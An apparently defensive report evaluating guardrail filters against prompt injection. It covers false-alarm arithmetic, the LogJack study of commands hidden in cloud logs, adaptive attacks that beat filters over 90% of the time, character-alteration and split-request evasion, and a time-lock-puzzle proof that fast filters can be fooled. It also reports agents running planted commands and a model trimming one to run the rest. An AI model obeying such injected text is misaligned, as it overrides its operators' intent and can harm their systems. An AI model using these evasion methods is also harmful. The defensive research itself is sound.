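A fairer method is to set every detector to the same false-positive rate and then compare detection rates. Goehausen and Sousa (2026) used it in *Gate AI* to compare their own detector with competitors. They complain that published tests often omit the threshold or adjust it for each set of prompts, which makes a detector look better than it would with one fixed setting. Operators can use this method with the newer AWS interface, which returns a score. It's harder with services that offer only a few levels, and impossible with one that returns only true or false.

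Another weakness of F1 scores is that they depend on the proportion of attacks in the test. A filter that flags every prompt is useless, but its detection rate is 100% and its precision equals the share of prompts that are attacks. In Palit and Woods's own set, where 76% of the prompts were attacks, it would have an F1 of 86%, higher than any of the security products they tested. In Sendín's test, where 37% were attacks, it would score 54%, higher than the 45% scored by Bedrock Guardrails, which an operator could actually use.

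Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, has the same problem. Prompt Shields had an accuracy of 50% on Palit and Woods's own prompts and 77% on deepset's, although its detection rate was nearly the same, at 36% and 39%. Most of deepset's prompts are harmless, so a filter that flags few prompts has higher accuracy on that set.

Some tests of the same products measure how well they detect prohibited content, such as advice on insider trading, rather than prompt attacks. *GuardSet-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), some of whose authors work for the company Virtue AI, tested whether 19 filters recognised content that breaks published rules in fields such as finance, law and education. In the cybersecurity portion, Bedrock Guardrails caught 80% of the violations and Azure Content Safety caught 2%. In finance, Bedrock caught 53% and Azure 0%.

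The providers also keep updating their filters, so the published rates may be out of date. It is better to test the filters with one's own language and traffic than to rely on those rates.

### Security, delay and usefulness

Stricter filtering usually blocks more harmless prompts along with more attacks, as Wavestone found when it tried higher sensitivity settings in Bedrock Guardrails and Model Armor. Even the lowest setting stopped most of Promptfoo's attacks, so an operator may gain little from the strictest one.

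Wang and colleagues made the most systematic measurements of this trade-off, but they didn't test the cloud services. They put 13 guardrail set-ups in front of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, and attacked it with nine methods. For each set-up, they measured how many attacks succeeded, how much delay and memory it added, and how many harmless prompts it flagged. The harmless prompts were 805 ordinary instructions and 1,000 prompts that only look dangerous.

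Four of the 13 set-ups illustrate the differences in speed and false alarms. Both scores range from 0 for the worst of the 13 to 1 for the best.

| Guardrail | Attack prompts passed | Attack success rate | Speed score | False-alarm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 23.7% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Prompt Guard, checking prompts | 59.7% | 16.3% | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| WildGuard, checking prompts | 35.2% | 14.3% | 0.88 | 0.46 |
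| WildGuard, checking responses | Not applicable | 15.8% | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| GuardReasoner, checking prompts | 28.0% | 13.5% | 0.18 | 0.56 |

GuardReasoner is a language model that reasons about each prompt before giving a verdict. It had the lowest attack success rate but added more delay than almost any other set-up. Prompt Guard added almost no delay but let through twice as many attack prompts as GuardReasoner. Their attack success rates differed by less than three percentage points because Llama 3 refused many of the attacks that Prompt Guard let through. The extra attacks that Prompt Guard lets through would matter more with a model that refuses less.

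WildGuard, another language model trained as a filter, can check either the prompt or the response. Wang and colleagues found that it flagged more than 10% of the harmless prompts that looked dangerous when it saw only the prompt, and fewer than 5% when it also saw the response. A harmless answer makes an alarming question easier to judge. The attack success rate hardly changed. Checking the response adds delay, since the check can't start until the model has finished its answer.

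Most of the set-ups added no more than half a second of delay. The highest false-positive rates were 22.1% on harmless prompts that look dangerous and 8.3% on ordinary instructions, each from a different guardrail. An operator whose customers ask about medicines or fraud will probably see more false alarms than in a test with everyday questions.

Wang and colleagues also averaged five scores into a single ranking. Prompt Guard came first even though it let most of the attacks through, partly because it uses almost no memory. Customers who rent a filter from a cloud provider don't supply the memory, and without that score WildGuard's response check would come first and Prompt Guard fourth. Any overall ranking depends on how the scores are weighted, and a bank might reasonably give more weight to stopping attacks than to speed.

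*TRACE* (2026) compares 18 guardrail models on safe and unsafe content and finds similarly large differences between them. The ShieldGemma models and Llama Guard 2 blocked safe material much more often than they missed unsafe material. PolyGuard-8B missed about 10% of unsafe prompts and blocked about 9% of safe ones.

### When attacks are rare

Attacks made up a far larger share of the traffic in all of these tests than they do in most applications. When attacks are rare, nearly everything a filter blocks can be harmless, even if the filter catches most attacks and blocks only a small percentage of harmless requests.

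Suppose the bank's assistant receives one million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. Its filter has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It catches 90 attacks and misses 10. It also blocks 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, or 9,999. Of the 10,089 requests it blocks, only 90 are attacks:

precision = 90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%

A better detection rate barely helps. If the filter caught all 100 attacks, precision would rise to only 1.0%. Reducing the false-positive rate has a much larger effect:

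| | 1% false positives | 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 90 | 90 |
| Attacks missed | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,999 | About 100 |
| Share of blocks that are attacks | 0.9% | 47% |

At 0.01%, almost half the blocked requests are attacks, and one person could review every block. At one minute each, 190 blocks take about three hours to review, while 10,089 take 168 hours, or a full eight-hour day for 21 people. The checks themselves cost far less than that many reviewers. At the prices Wavestone lists, checking a million requests of 1,000 characters each would cost $380 a day with Microsoft, $150 with AWS and about $25 with Google.

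The same calculation applies to Sendín's test, where 37% of the prompts were attacks. In that test, 76% of the prompts Model Armor blocked were attacks. With the same detection and false-positive rates, but only 100 attacks in a million requests, Model Armor would catch 85 attacks and block about 155,000 harmless requests, so about 0.05% of the requests it blocked would be attacks. Bedrock Guardrails would catch 33 attacks and block about 69,000 harmless requests, which is almost the same proportion. Real traffic would probably trigger fewer false alarms, because the test deliberately included ambiguous prompts, but the false-positive rate would have to fall by a factor of more than 1,000 before most blocked requests were attacks.

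Few published false-alarm rates come close to 0.01%. Platform 1 blocked 0.1% of harmless prompts and caught only about half the attacks. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports rates between 0.1% and 2.2% for four filters, including its own, on one set of harmless prompts. None of the four is a cloud guardrail service. The tests with no false alarms used only a few hundred harmless prompts, which is too few to show that a rate is as low as 0.01%. At that rate, a tester would expect one false alarm in 10,000 prompts.

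Goehausen and Sousa set their detector's false-alarm limit at 1%, which they describe as roughly the level above which people start to ignore or bypass a filter. That limit seems too high for a busy service, because staff see the number of alarms, not the rate. At 1%, a million requests would produce about 10,000 false alarms, while an internal tool with 500 requests a day would produce about five a day, which one person could easily handle.

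### False alarms and delay in agents

A customer whose question is wrongly blocked may only have to reword it, but a single false alarm can stop an agent partway through a long task. If the filter checks 20 harmless steps per task with a false-positive rate of 1%, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 18% of tasks. At a rate of 0.01%, it will interrupt 0.2%.

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured this effect on agents that carry out physical tasks. Without a guardrail, one agent completed 61.9% of its safe tasks. A version of Llama Guard with a false-positive rate of 2.7% reduced that to 59.2%. EMBGuard had a false-positive rate of 26.8% when it checked the agent's plans, and the agent completed 45.2% of its safe tasks. Checks on plans caused more false alarms than checks at the earlier perception stage, probably because a list of concrete actions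 sounds more dangerous out of context.

Delay also adds up over many steps. Palit and Woods measured about 0.35 seconds per prompt for Prompt Shields. A customer would hardly notice one check, but twenty in a row would add seven seconds. Rebuff, an open-source filter in the same test, took 29 seconds per prompt, which is too slow for almost any conversation.

Sendín's processing times are harder to interpret because they depend partly on how many requests each service accepts at once. His whole set took about 10 minutes with Cisco, 30 with Microsoft, an hour with Google and two hours with AWS. At the default quota of 1,200 queries a minute for Google's Model Armor, 80,000 prompts would take 67 minutes however quickly the filter processed each one. An operator can measure how long customers will wait by timing single requests from the application at the busiest hour.

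## Can it catch instructions hidden in documents, logs and tool results?

Published tests of cloud filters mostly used attacks in the user's own message. Agents also read emails, web pages and logs that outsiders can write to, and the little evidence available suggests the filters are much worse at catching attacks there. In an April 2026 test of 32 attacks hidden in cloud logs, Prompt Shields flagged one and Model Armor flagged none.

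### Why the same sentence can be harmless or an attack

Suppose someone sends an email asking the recipient's assistant to confirm that a contract has arrived. If the user told the assistant to answer such emails, it should reply. If the user asked only for a summary, a reply would let an outsider decide what the assistant does. The email is identical in both cases, so a filter that reads only the email can't tell whether the assistant should reply.

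Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard on 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed by one clause, and only one of them claimed that the assistant already had authority to act. Guessing would score an email with the claim higher than one without it 50% of the time. The older version did so 43% of the time and the newer one 59%.

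The test is hard for these classifiers because the emails contain none of the usual override phrases. Even a better classifier would struggle, since a true claim of authority and a false one can use identical words. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed rule can stop every such attack, because a rule that rejects all claims of prior approval also rejects the genuine ones. Their argument is informal and assumes that nobody can check the claim. An application that can look up the approval in the company's own records has a better chance of telling true claims from false ones.

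Text can be an attack even if it contains no instruction. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, gives the example of an agent that settles a refund dispute. The user tells it to take the amount from the platform's order record, which lists $899.99, but the buyer's evidence puts the refund at $1,074.99. The study classes the buyer's figure as an injection because the buyer has no authority over the amount. If the user had asked only why the buyer wanted a refund, a false reason would be misinformation, because the buyer is the right source for that answer. A filter that applied this definition would need the user's request and a list of who may decide what, and neither is in the document.

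### The LogJack test

Software writes logs as it runs, and engineers read them to find out why something failed. Some companies give this job to agents and let them run commands to fix the fault. The error messages in logs often repeat what a user typed, so a member of the public who triggers an error may be able to put text where the agent will read it.

In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested whether filters and models would recognise instructions hidden in logs and error reports. He works at Amazon but did the study independently. He wrote 42 samples and stored them in real AWS services. Ten were harmless controls, some of which recorded repairs that engineers had already completed. The other 32 each contained a planted command that would, for example, widen someone's permissions, steal data or run outside code. Some of the attacks were obvious, while others imitated a company's repair procedures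 or split up the command.

The test agent could read the logs and call tools to run commands, but Shah's software intercepted every command before it ran. The software also sent each tool result to the filters and recorded their verdicts without blocking any of them, so the models read every attack.

Prompt Shields flagged only the most obvious attack. ProtectAI's open classifier also caught one attack, and wrongly flagged one of the controls. Microsoft's list of document attacks includes commands to steal data or gain unauthorised privileges, so Prompt Shields missed many attacks of a kind it is supposed to detect.

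Bedrock's filter produced no result because it checks tool results only if the application submits them separately, and Shah gives no detection rate for tool results submitted that way. He therefore doesn't have enough data to conclude that log formatting defeats all three providers' filters.

Shah reports that the filters flagged the same text when he removed the log format around it. He thinks timestamps, service names and error codes make the planted command look like routine operational text. He gives no figures for this comparison, so readers can't tell how large the effect was.

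*Confidently Wrong* (2026) offers some independent support from open classifiers. ProtectAI's classifier scored an instruction at 0.600 inside 600 characters of meaningless filler, but only 0.007 inside the same amount of ordinary text. Prompt Guard 2 scored the instruction near zero whatever surrounded it, apparently because the wording was harmless. Ordinary surrounding text therefore explains the first classifier's failure but not the second's, and the cloud filters could have either weakness.

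LogJack is a small study, so a filter that missed all 32 attacks could still catch several per cent of such attacks in general. One person wrote all the attacks and judged how well disguised they were. Shah doesn't say which Prompt Shields field received the logs or which confidence level he chose for Model Armor. He identified dangerous commands with an unvalidated list of text patterns, and he didn't test any commercial debugging agents.

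Shah reported Model Armor's misses to Google's reward programme for security flaws. Google replied that guardrail bypasses are out of scope, "regardless of how serious, creative, or easy the exploit is". Google has updated the filter since the test, so Shah's result for Model Armor may be out of date.

### What the models did with the planted commands

Shah ran each entry five times on eight models, which gave 160 attack trials per model for each system prompt. The standard prompt told the agent that it could run commands to investigate and fix problems. Another version added an instruction to report its findings and not execute any fixes. The table shows how often each model tried to run a command.

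| Model | Planted command, standard prompt | Any dangerous command, standard prompt | Any dangerous command on harmless controls, standard prompt | Planted command, told not to execute fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
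| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

One added instruction cut the rate to 2% or less for every model except Llama. It also stopped all eight models from running dangerous commands on the harmless controls. But the agent no longer fixes anything, so the instruction only suits operators who want a diagnosis.

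Llama's 44% on the controls is a separate problem. Those entries contained no attack, so even a perfect filter would have let them through. Opus ran dangerous commands about as often on the controls as on the attacks, so some of its commands in the attack trials may have been unrelated to the attack.

Some of the models recognised far more attacks than the filters did. Opus identified the injection in 80% of trials and Sonnet in 72%, although Llama never did. But recognising an attack didn't always prevent harm. In one case, Gemini removed the suspicious part of a planted command and tried to run the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system.

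*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) studied a related risk, in which an attacker plants text in the logs that a security team's model reads. On average, the injections succeeded 26.6% of the time with a simple prompt and 11.8% with the strongest defence tested, which constrained the model's output. When an injection worked on a model recommending a response, the model advised the team to take no action on a confirmed attack.

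Cleaning the logs before the model reads them may work better. The survey *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which misleading log data led agents to compromise the systems they managed. A cleaning step that accounted for the data's structure blocked these attacks without harming normal performance.

### Incidents in deployed products

Google's Gemini Cloud Assist, which summarises log entries for Google Cloud customers and suggests what to do about them, was vulnerable to hidden instructions. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* explains that an attacker could plant instructions in a customer's logs and wait for the customer to ask for an analysis. The assistant might then misuse its connections to other services or show the customer a convincing phishing link.

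Tenable, a security company, rated the flaw as medium severity. It published the finding on 30 September 2025 with two other Gemini flaws, and Google has fixed all three, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Tenable's researchers found the flaw, so this is evidence that a real product was vulnerable, but not that criminals had exploited it.

Shah describes a real case in which an attacker put a malicious prompt into an extension for Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. The prompt contained instructions to delete stored data, shut down servers and remove user accounts. It arrived inside the software, so an operator who screened only documents and web pages would not have checked it.

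### Detectors built for tool results

Some newer open classifiers do much better on tool results than the cloud filters did in LogJack. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen open classifiers but no cloud services. Liu used AgentDojo, which simulates office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Both include the tool calls that solve each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model to collect harmless results, then again with attacks planted in the data. He also used BIPIA, an older test built from emails, tables and code.

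Liu set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless texts in each test, then measured the detection rate. The last two columns show false alarms on AgentDojo at the default threshold. A task counts as stopped if the detector flags any of the task's harmless tool results.

| Detector | Detection rate, BIPIA | Detection rate, AgentDojo | Detection rate, τ-bench | Harmless tool results flagged | Tasks stopped |
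|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% | 59.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 30.1% | 69.1% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% | 17.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

An operator who chose PIGuard for its BIPIA score would miss nearly every AgentDojo attack at this threshold. At its default threshold, PIGuard catches more attacks but also flags harmless messages, such as a confirmation that a password has changed.

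The detectors worked best on text in the same form as their training examples. PIGuard's training data included more than 1,000 complete BIPIA inputs. It also included most of the attacks Liu used in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of those attacks and 55.8% of the ones missing from its training data, so training on the wording didn't help. Horizon-Labs was trained on tool results with planted instructions, and it led both agent tests even though its training data included none of their attacks.

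A lack of training on logs could therefore explain the cloud filters' results in LogJack. No one can check this unless the providers publish their training data.

Labeling where a text came from can also change whether a detector flags it. The detector Sheltron, which accepts such a label, flagged 85.6% of τ-bench's harmless texts when they were labeled "other" and 4.4% when they were labeled as tool results. AWS's newer checking interface has no such label.

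Open classifiers are still unreliable across languages. *AgentShield* (2026) found that ProtectAI's classifier flagged 97.5% of harmless prompts in Kurdish and 75% in Arabic, while Prompt Guard missed almost every attack in any language.

### PromptArmor

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary language model as the filter. The model reads each tool result before the agent does and checks whether it contains an injected instruction. It can use the user's task as context, so it may detect an instruction unrelated to that task. If it finds an injected instruction, it quotes the passage and a program deletes it, so the agent can continue with the rest of the text.

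The test used four standard attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark. In the attack success rate below, an attacker's goal counts as achieved if any of the four worked.

| Defence | Evasion rate | False-positive rate | Attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | Not applicable | 54.5% | 64.3% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.13% | 0.56% | 0% | 72.0% |
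| PromptArmor with o4-mini | 0.47% | 0.34% | 0.08% | 76.4% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 15.7% | 11.2% | 6.8% | 51.4% |
| ProtectAI's classifier | 22.0% | 28.4% | 18.9% | 29.7% |

GPT-3.5 did even worse when the prompt didn't define "prompt injection", missing 60% of the attacks. Of three Qwen3 models, the smallest was almost useless as a filter, while the largest, with 32 billion parameters, came close to GPT-4.1.

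It is less clear how much the context contributed, because the experiments varied the model and its instructions but not whether the model received the user's task. When Liu gave the user's request to two smaller models (7 and 8 billion parameters), they caught only 54% to 78% of the attacks in the two agent tests. Much of PromptArmor's success may therefore come from the larger model's ability to understand text.

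AgentDojo is also a fairly easy test, because its attacks are explicit commands to the model, unlike the disguised repair instructions in LogJack. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also points out that some of AgentDojo's attacks overwrite information the agent needs, such as the details of a bill, so the agent couldn't complete the task with any defence. On *AgentDyn* (2026), which has more open-ended tasks, GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks with the defences built around it than without a defence, and most of those defences blocked too much.

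Zhang and colleagues tested another defence that uses a language model to find and remove injections, using 90 tasks and five agent models. Attacks that gave the agent a false fact, such as a wrong refund total, succeeded 12.1% of the time, compared with 2.4% for attacks that told it what to do. The filter removed false facts much less often because they look like ordinary data.

PromptArmor also needs an extra model call for every tool result. At GPT-4.1's false-positive rate, about 11% of tasks with 20 harmless tool results would have at least one false alarm, if errors are independent. A false alarm may do little harm, because PromptArmor deletes the flagged passage and lets the task continue, but the agent might have needed that passage.

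### Marking untrusted text

Another approach is to mark outside text as less trustworthy. Microsoft's Spotlighting, which is off by default, does this by converting documents to base-64, a standard encoding that represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Microsoft doesn't charge extra for the feature, but it does bill for the additional tokens. The model also sometimes mentions the encoding in its answers, which could confuse a bank's customers.

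Published tests mostly cover a simpler form of marking, which puts delimiters around the text and tells the model not to obey anything inside them. Delimiters reduced the attack success rate only slightly, from 54.5% to 51.5% in Shi and colleagues' test on AgentDojo and from 17.0% to 15.6% in Zhang and colleagues' test. Base-64 encoding may work better or worse, so these figures don't show whether a Microsoft customer should turn Spotlighting on.

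Repeating the user's request after each tool result cut the rate more, to 29.9% in the AgentDojo test and 10.4% in Zhang and colleagues' test. An operator can do this without buying anything. Neither method produces a verdict, so an operator who uses only these two will have no record of attempted attacks.

### Defences that limit what the agent can do

An operator can also limit the damage from undetected attacks. Shah recommends narrow permissions, human approval of changes and a check on every command before it runs. The Tencent study *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also looks for controls to put between untrusted content and sensitive actions.

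Narrow permissions are the most dependable of these. Llama still ran planted commands in 30% of trials after Shah told it not to execute fixes, but it couldn't have run any without a tool for running commands. A read-only agent can still mislead people. It might tell a security team to ignore a real attack or, like Gemini Cloud Assist, show someone a phishing link.

Human approval works only if the reviewer can see what led the agent to propose the change. In LogJack, Devstral's stated reason for one planted command was that the logs documented the solution. A reviewer who saw only that explanation might well approve the command. The approval request should therefore show where the command came from and whether outsiders could have written that text.

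A guardrail can check the action the model proposes, regardless of how the attacker persuaded the model. Shah suggests allowing commands that only read data, asking a person before running those that change something, and blocking general shell commands and changes to permissions. He says checking commands partly worked in his test, but he gives no detection rates. *ActGuard* (2026) also checks actions before they run and reports that few attacks succeeded. Its method doesn't require setting the agent's whole plan in advance or discarding entire tool results.

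Such checks can miss an attack that changes only a detail of a legitimate action. In the refund example, the agent is supposed to issue a refund, so a rule that allows refunds will also allow one for the wrong amount. Zhang and colleagues tested three defences of this kind:

| Defence | What it checks | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 17.0% | 95.3% |
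| Progent | Whether a policy written for the task allows the tool call | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| ARGUS | Whether the request or apparently harmless evidence supports the action | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| CaMeL | Whether important values, such as an amount or recipient, came from a trusted source | 1.3% | 13.3% |

CaMeL blocked nearly all the attacks but also most of the legitimate work. Progent hardly reduced the attacks, because they used tools that the task required. The test consisted entirely of attacks on details, so it doesn't show how well these defences would stop an agent from running an unrelated command.

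Vague requests make these defences harder to use. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user left the agent to work out what to do from what it read. If a customer tells the bank's assistant to "deal with" an email, a payment requested in that email could be one the customer wants to make or part of an attack. If the customer asks the assistant to pay a named company, the bank can take the account number from the customer's saved payees and ignore any number in the email.

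## What happens when the attacker adapts to the filter?

Most published tests of guardrail services use attacks written in advance. A real attacker can see that a prompt failed, change it and send it again. In October 2025, researchers used this method against twelve defences, including Google's Model Armor, and reported success rates above 90% against most of them.

### A fixed list and an attacker who tries again

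Suppose a filter flags 99 of the 100 attacks on a tester's list, a detection rate of 99%. An attacker who discovers the one attack it misses can send that attack every time, and the filter will catch none of those attempts until the provider updates it. The 99% is an average over the list, so it doesn't apply to attackers who repeat what works instead of choosing prompts at random.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker sends a prompt, uses the result to revise it, and tries again. Sometimes the only feedback is whether the application answered or refused. An attacker who can also see the filter's score or the model's full reply learns more from each attempt.

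A fixed list of test attacks consists of ones that worked for other people, often against other systems. Testing with it shows whether a filter recognises attacks already in circulation, which is useful because many attackers copy them, but it doesn't measure how long someone would need to find a new one that gets through.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) is mainly an argument about how to test defences. It objects that researchers usually test a new defence on a fixed set of old attacks, or run a general-purpose attack program with a small budget and no changes to suit the defence. Research on image classifiers had the same problem, and simple variations on known attacks repeatedly defeated defences published at leading conferences.

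By the stricter standard used in computer security, a defence is robust only if the strongest attackers can't reliably break it, even when they know how it works and have plenty of computing power. A test can at best show that capable attackers tried hard and failed, which doesn't prove that the defence meets this standard.

Nasr and colleagues therefore tested whether a well-resourced attacker could break each defence at all, rather than how few resources an attack would need. Depending on the defence, the attacker had access to the model's internals, its output scores or only its answers. In the tests of filters, an automated program received the filter's verdict and confidence score for each attempt, and could make up to 800 attempts per scenario.

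Three of the defences rely on prompting. One targets jailbreaks. The other two target prompt injections, one with the delimiter form of Spotlighting and the other by repeating the user's request after the outside text. Nasr and colleagues report that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two injection defences, while their own adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

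The 1% is a best case. With Spotlighting on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attacks already worked 28% of the time, and the adaptive ones worked 99% of the time. The largest increase was on a version of Llama that its developers had trained to resist injections, where the success rate with Spotlighting rose from 1% to 99%. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini was more resistant. None of the fixed attacks worked on it, and the adaptive ones worked 47% of the time with Spotlighting and 69% with the repeated request.

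Four of the twelve defences are filters. These are their results on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, except that the last column covers all of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks:

| Filter | Fixed attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median attempts to first success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attacks, GPT-5 Mini | User tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 74% |
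| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 59% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 72% |
| ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 39% |

(The medians leave out scenarios in which no attempt succeeded. The ProtectAI rates leave out some tasks that its filter made impossible, so its 81% isn't directly comparable with the 75% for no filter.)

Model Armor made the attacker's work harder. It cut the attack success rate by 10 percentage points with Gemini and 19 with GPT-5 Mini, and the typical successful attack on Gemini took 22 attempts instead of 13. But replacing Gemini with GPT-5 Mini, without any filter, cut the rate by 25 points. Model Armor also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the Gemini agent completed from 74% to 59%. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with it.

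Many of the successful prompts read like routine notes or company procedures, as some of LogJack's planted commands did. Nasr and colleagues argue that a filter couldn't flag such text, especially out of context, without also flagging many harmless documents. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

They also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. People and the program both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because many of them worked on each scenario and the program had only one run. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%, and two others who tried them all scored lower than the program.

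Nasr and colleagues list the human attackers' results by defence but don't include Model Armor, so its 90% comes from the program alone. The program also had access to the filter's confidence score, which a customer of the bank wouldn't normally see. Google has since updated Model Armor, and these figures don't show how the current version would do.

### Why a model can follow text that its filter can't read

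A filter has to check every prompt quickly and with little computing power, so it is usually much smaller than the model it protects. One version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 has 86 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Llama 3.3, one of the models in the adaptive tests, has 70 billion, about 800 times as many. The larger model has usually learned from far more text, including unusual spellings, rare languages and encodings, so it may be able to interpret an instruction that the filter cannot.

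In April 2025, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, reported that after they altered the characters of known attacks, Prompt Shields missed an average of 72% of the prompt injections and 60% of the jailbreaks. It had missed 41% and 10% of the originals. (They call the evasion rate the "attack success rate".)

The researchers work at Lancaster University and Mindgard, an AI security company. They did some checks to confirm that altered prompts still worked on a model, but they say this needs more rigorous measurement. They informed Microsoft before publishing, so Prompt Shields may now handle these alterations better.

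### A theorem about filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) also uses the gap between filter and model to prove mathematically that, for some models, no fast filter can tell attack prompts from harmless ones.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a kind of cryptographic lock that takes little time to make and a long time to open. In the standard version, the solver starts with a number *r* and squares it *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number *n*:

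solution = r^(2^t) mod n

Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so using more computers doesn't help. Whoever made *n* by multiplying two secret prime numbers knows a shortcut and can find the solution almost at once.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle and encrypts a forbidden request, using the solution as the key. To anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, the result looks like random digits.
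2. A program that writes harmless prompts makes many random choices of wording. The attacker runs it with those digits in place of the random choices, and gets an ordinary-looking prompt.
3. The model in the proof recovers the digits from the wording, spends the time needed to solve the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.
4. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. It can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one, so to block such attacks it would have to block harmless prompts at about the same rate.

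The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles are as slow to solve as cryptographers believe, that the filter is significantly faster than the model and has no access to the model's internals, and that harmless prompts vary enough to hide the digits. Ball and colleagues defend the assumption about speed by asking why anyone with a filter as capable as the model would still use the model, and how they would know that the filter itself was safe. One answer is that an operator might reasonably pay for a large filter to check a model that can take actions, because the filter only returns a verdict.

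The most important limitation is that Ball and colleagues built the model to look for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. They argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them, and cite a 2016 attack on the Ethereum blockchain that cost more than $60 million.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that a fast filter will work in front of every model, but it has little bearing on ordinary attackers, who write sentences that existing models can follow. It doesn't predict an evasion rate, and it is compatible with a filter that catches 99.9% of the attacks people actually send.

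Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that check responses, including filters slower than the model. In that proof, neither the model nor the filter can work out directly which responses are harmful. A bank that wants to keep account numbers out of responses doesn't have that problem, because it knows what to look for.

### Making attacks expensive

A filter that determined attackers can eventually beat may still be worth having if each attack takes days of skilled work. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, although testers from the UK AI Security Institute broke every system they tried. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful requests.

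The most thoroughly documented attempt to make evasion harder is Anthropic's. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a set of rules, the "constitution", that describes permitted and forbidden content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model wrote training examples for each category, and other programs translated and paraphrased them and wrapped them in known jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues used these examples to train one classifier that checks prompts and another that checks the answer as the protected model writes it and can stop the answer partway through.

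They then invited 405 people to break the system, of whom about 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on nearly all questions in a subject. Participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and knew how the system was built. In more than 3,000 hours of estimated effort, nobody submitted a jailbreak that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The most successful participant needed several approaches to get six answers as detailed as the unprotected model's.

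This version was impractical because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai. A later version refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the model did without classifiers, and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. It blocked more than 95% of a set of automated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone. But the 3,000 hours of human attacks tested the earlier version, so that strong result may not hold for the later one.

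Sharma and colleagues also trained classifiers of five sizes. The larger ones consistently caught more attacks at the same false-positive rate, which fits the idea that small filters are at a disadvantage.

A follow-up paper a year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), reports that attackers had found four universal jailbreaks in a previous version, after an average of 27 hours each. Some attacks split up a request so that no part of it looked harmful, while others disguised the answer. The response classifier had missed disguised answers because it didn't receive the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the prompt and response together, then looked for ways to reduce the compute it needed.

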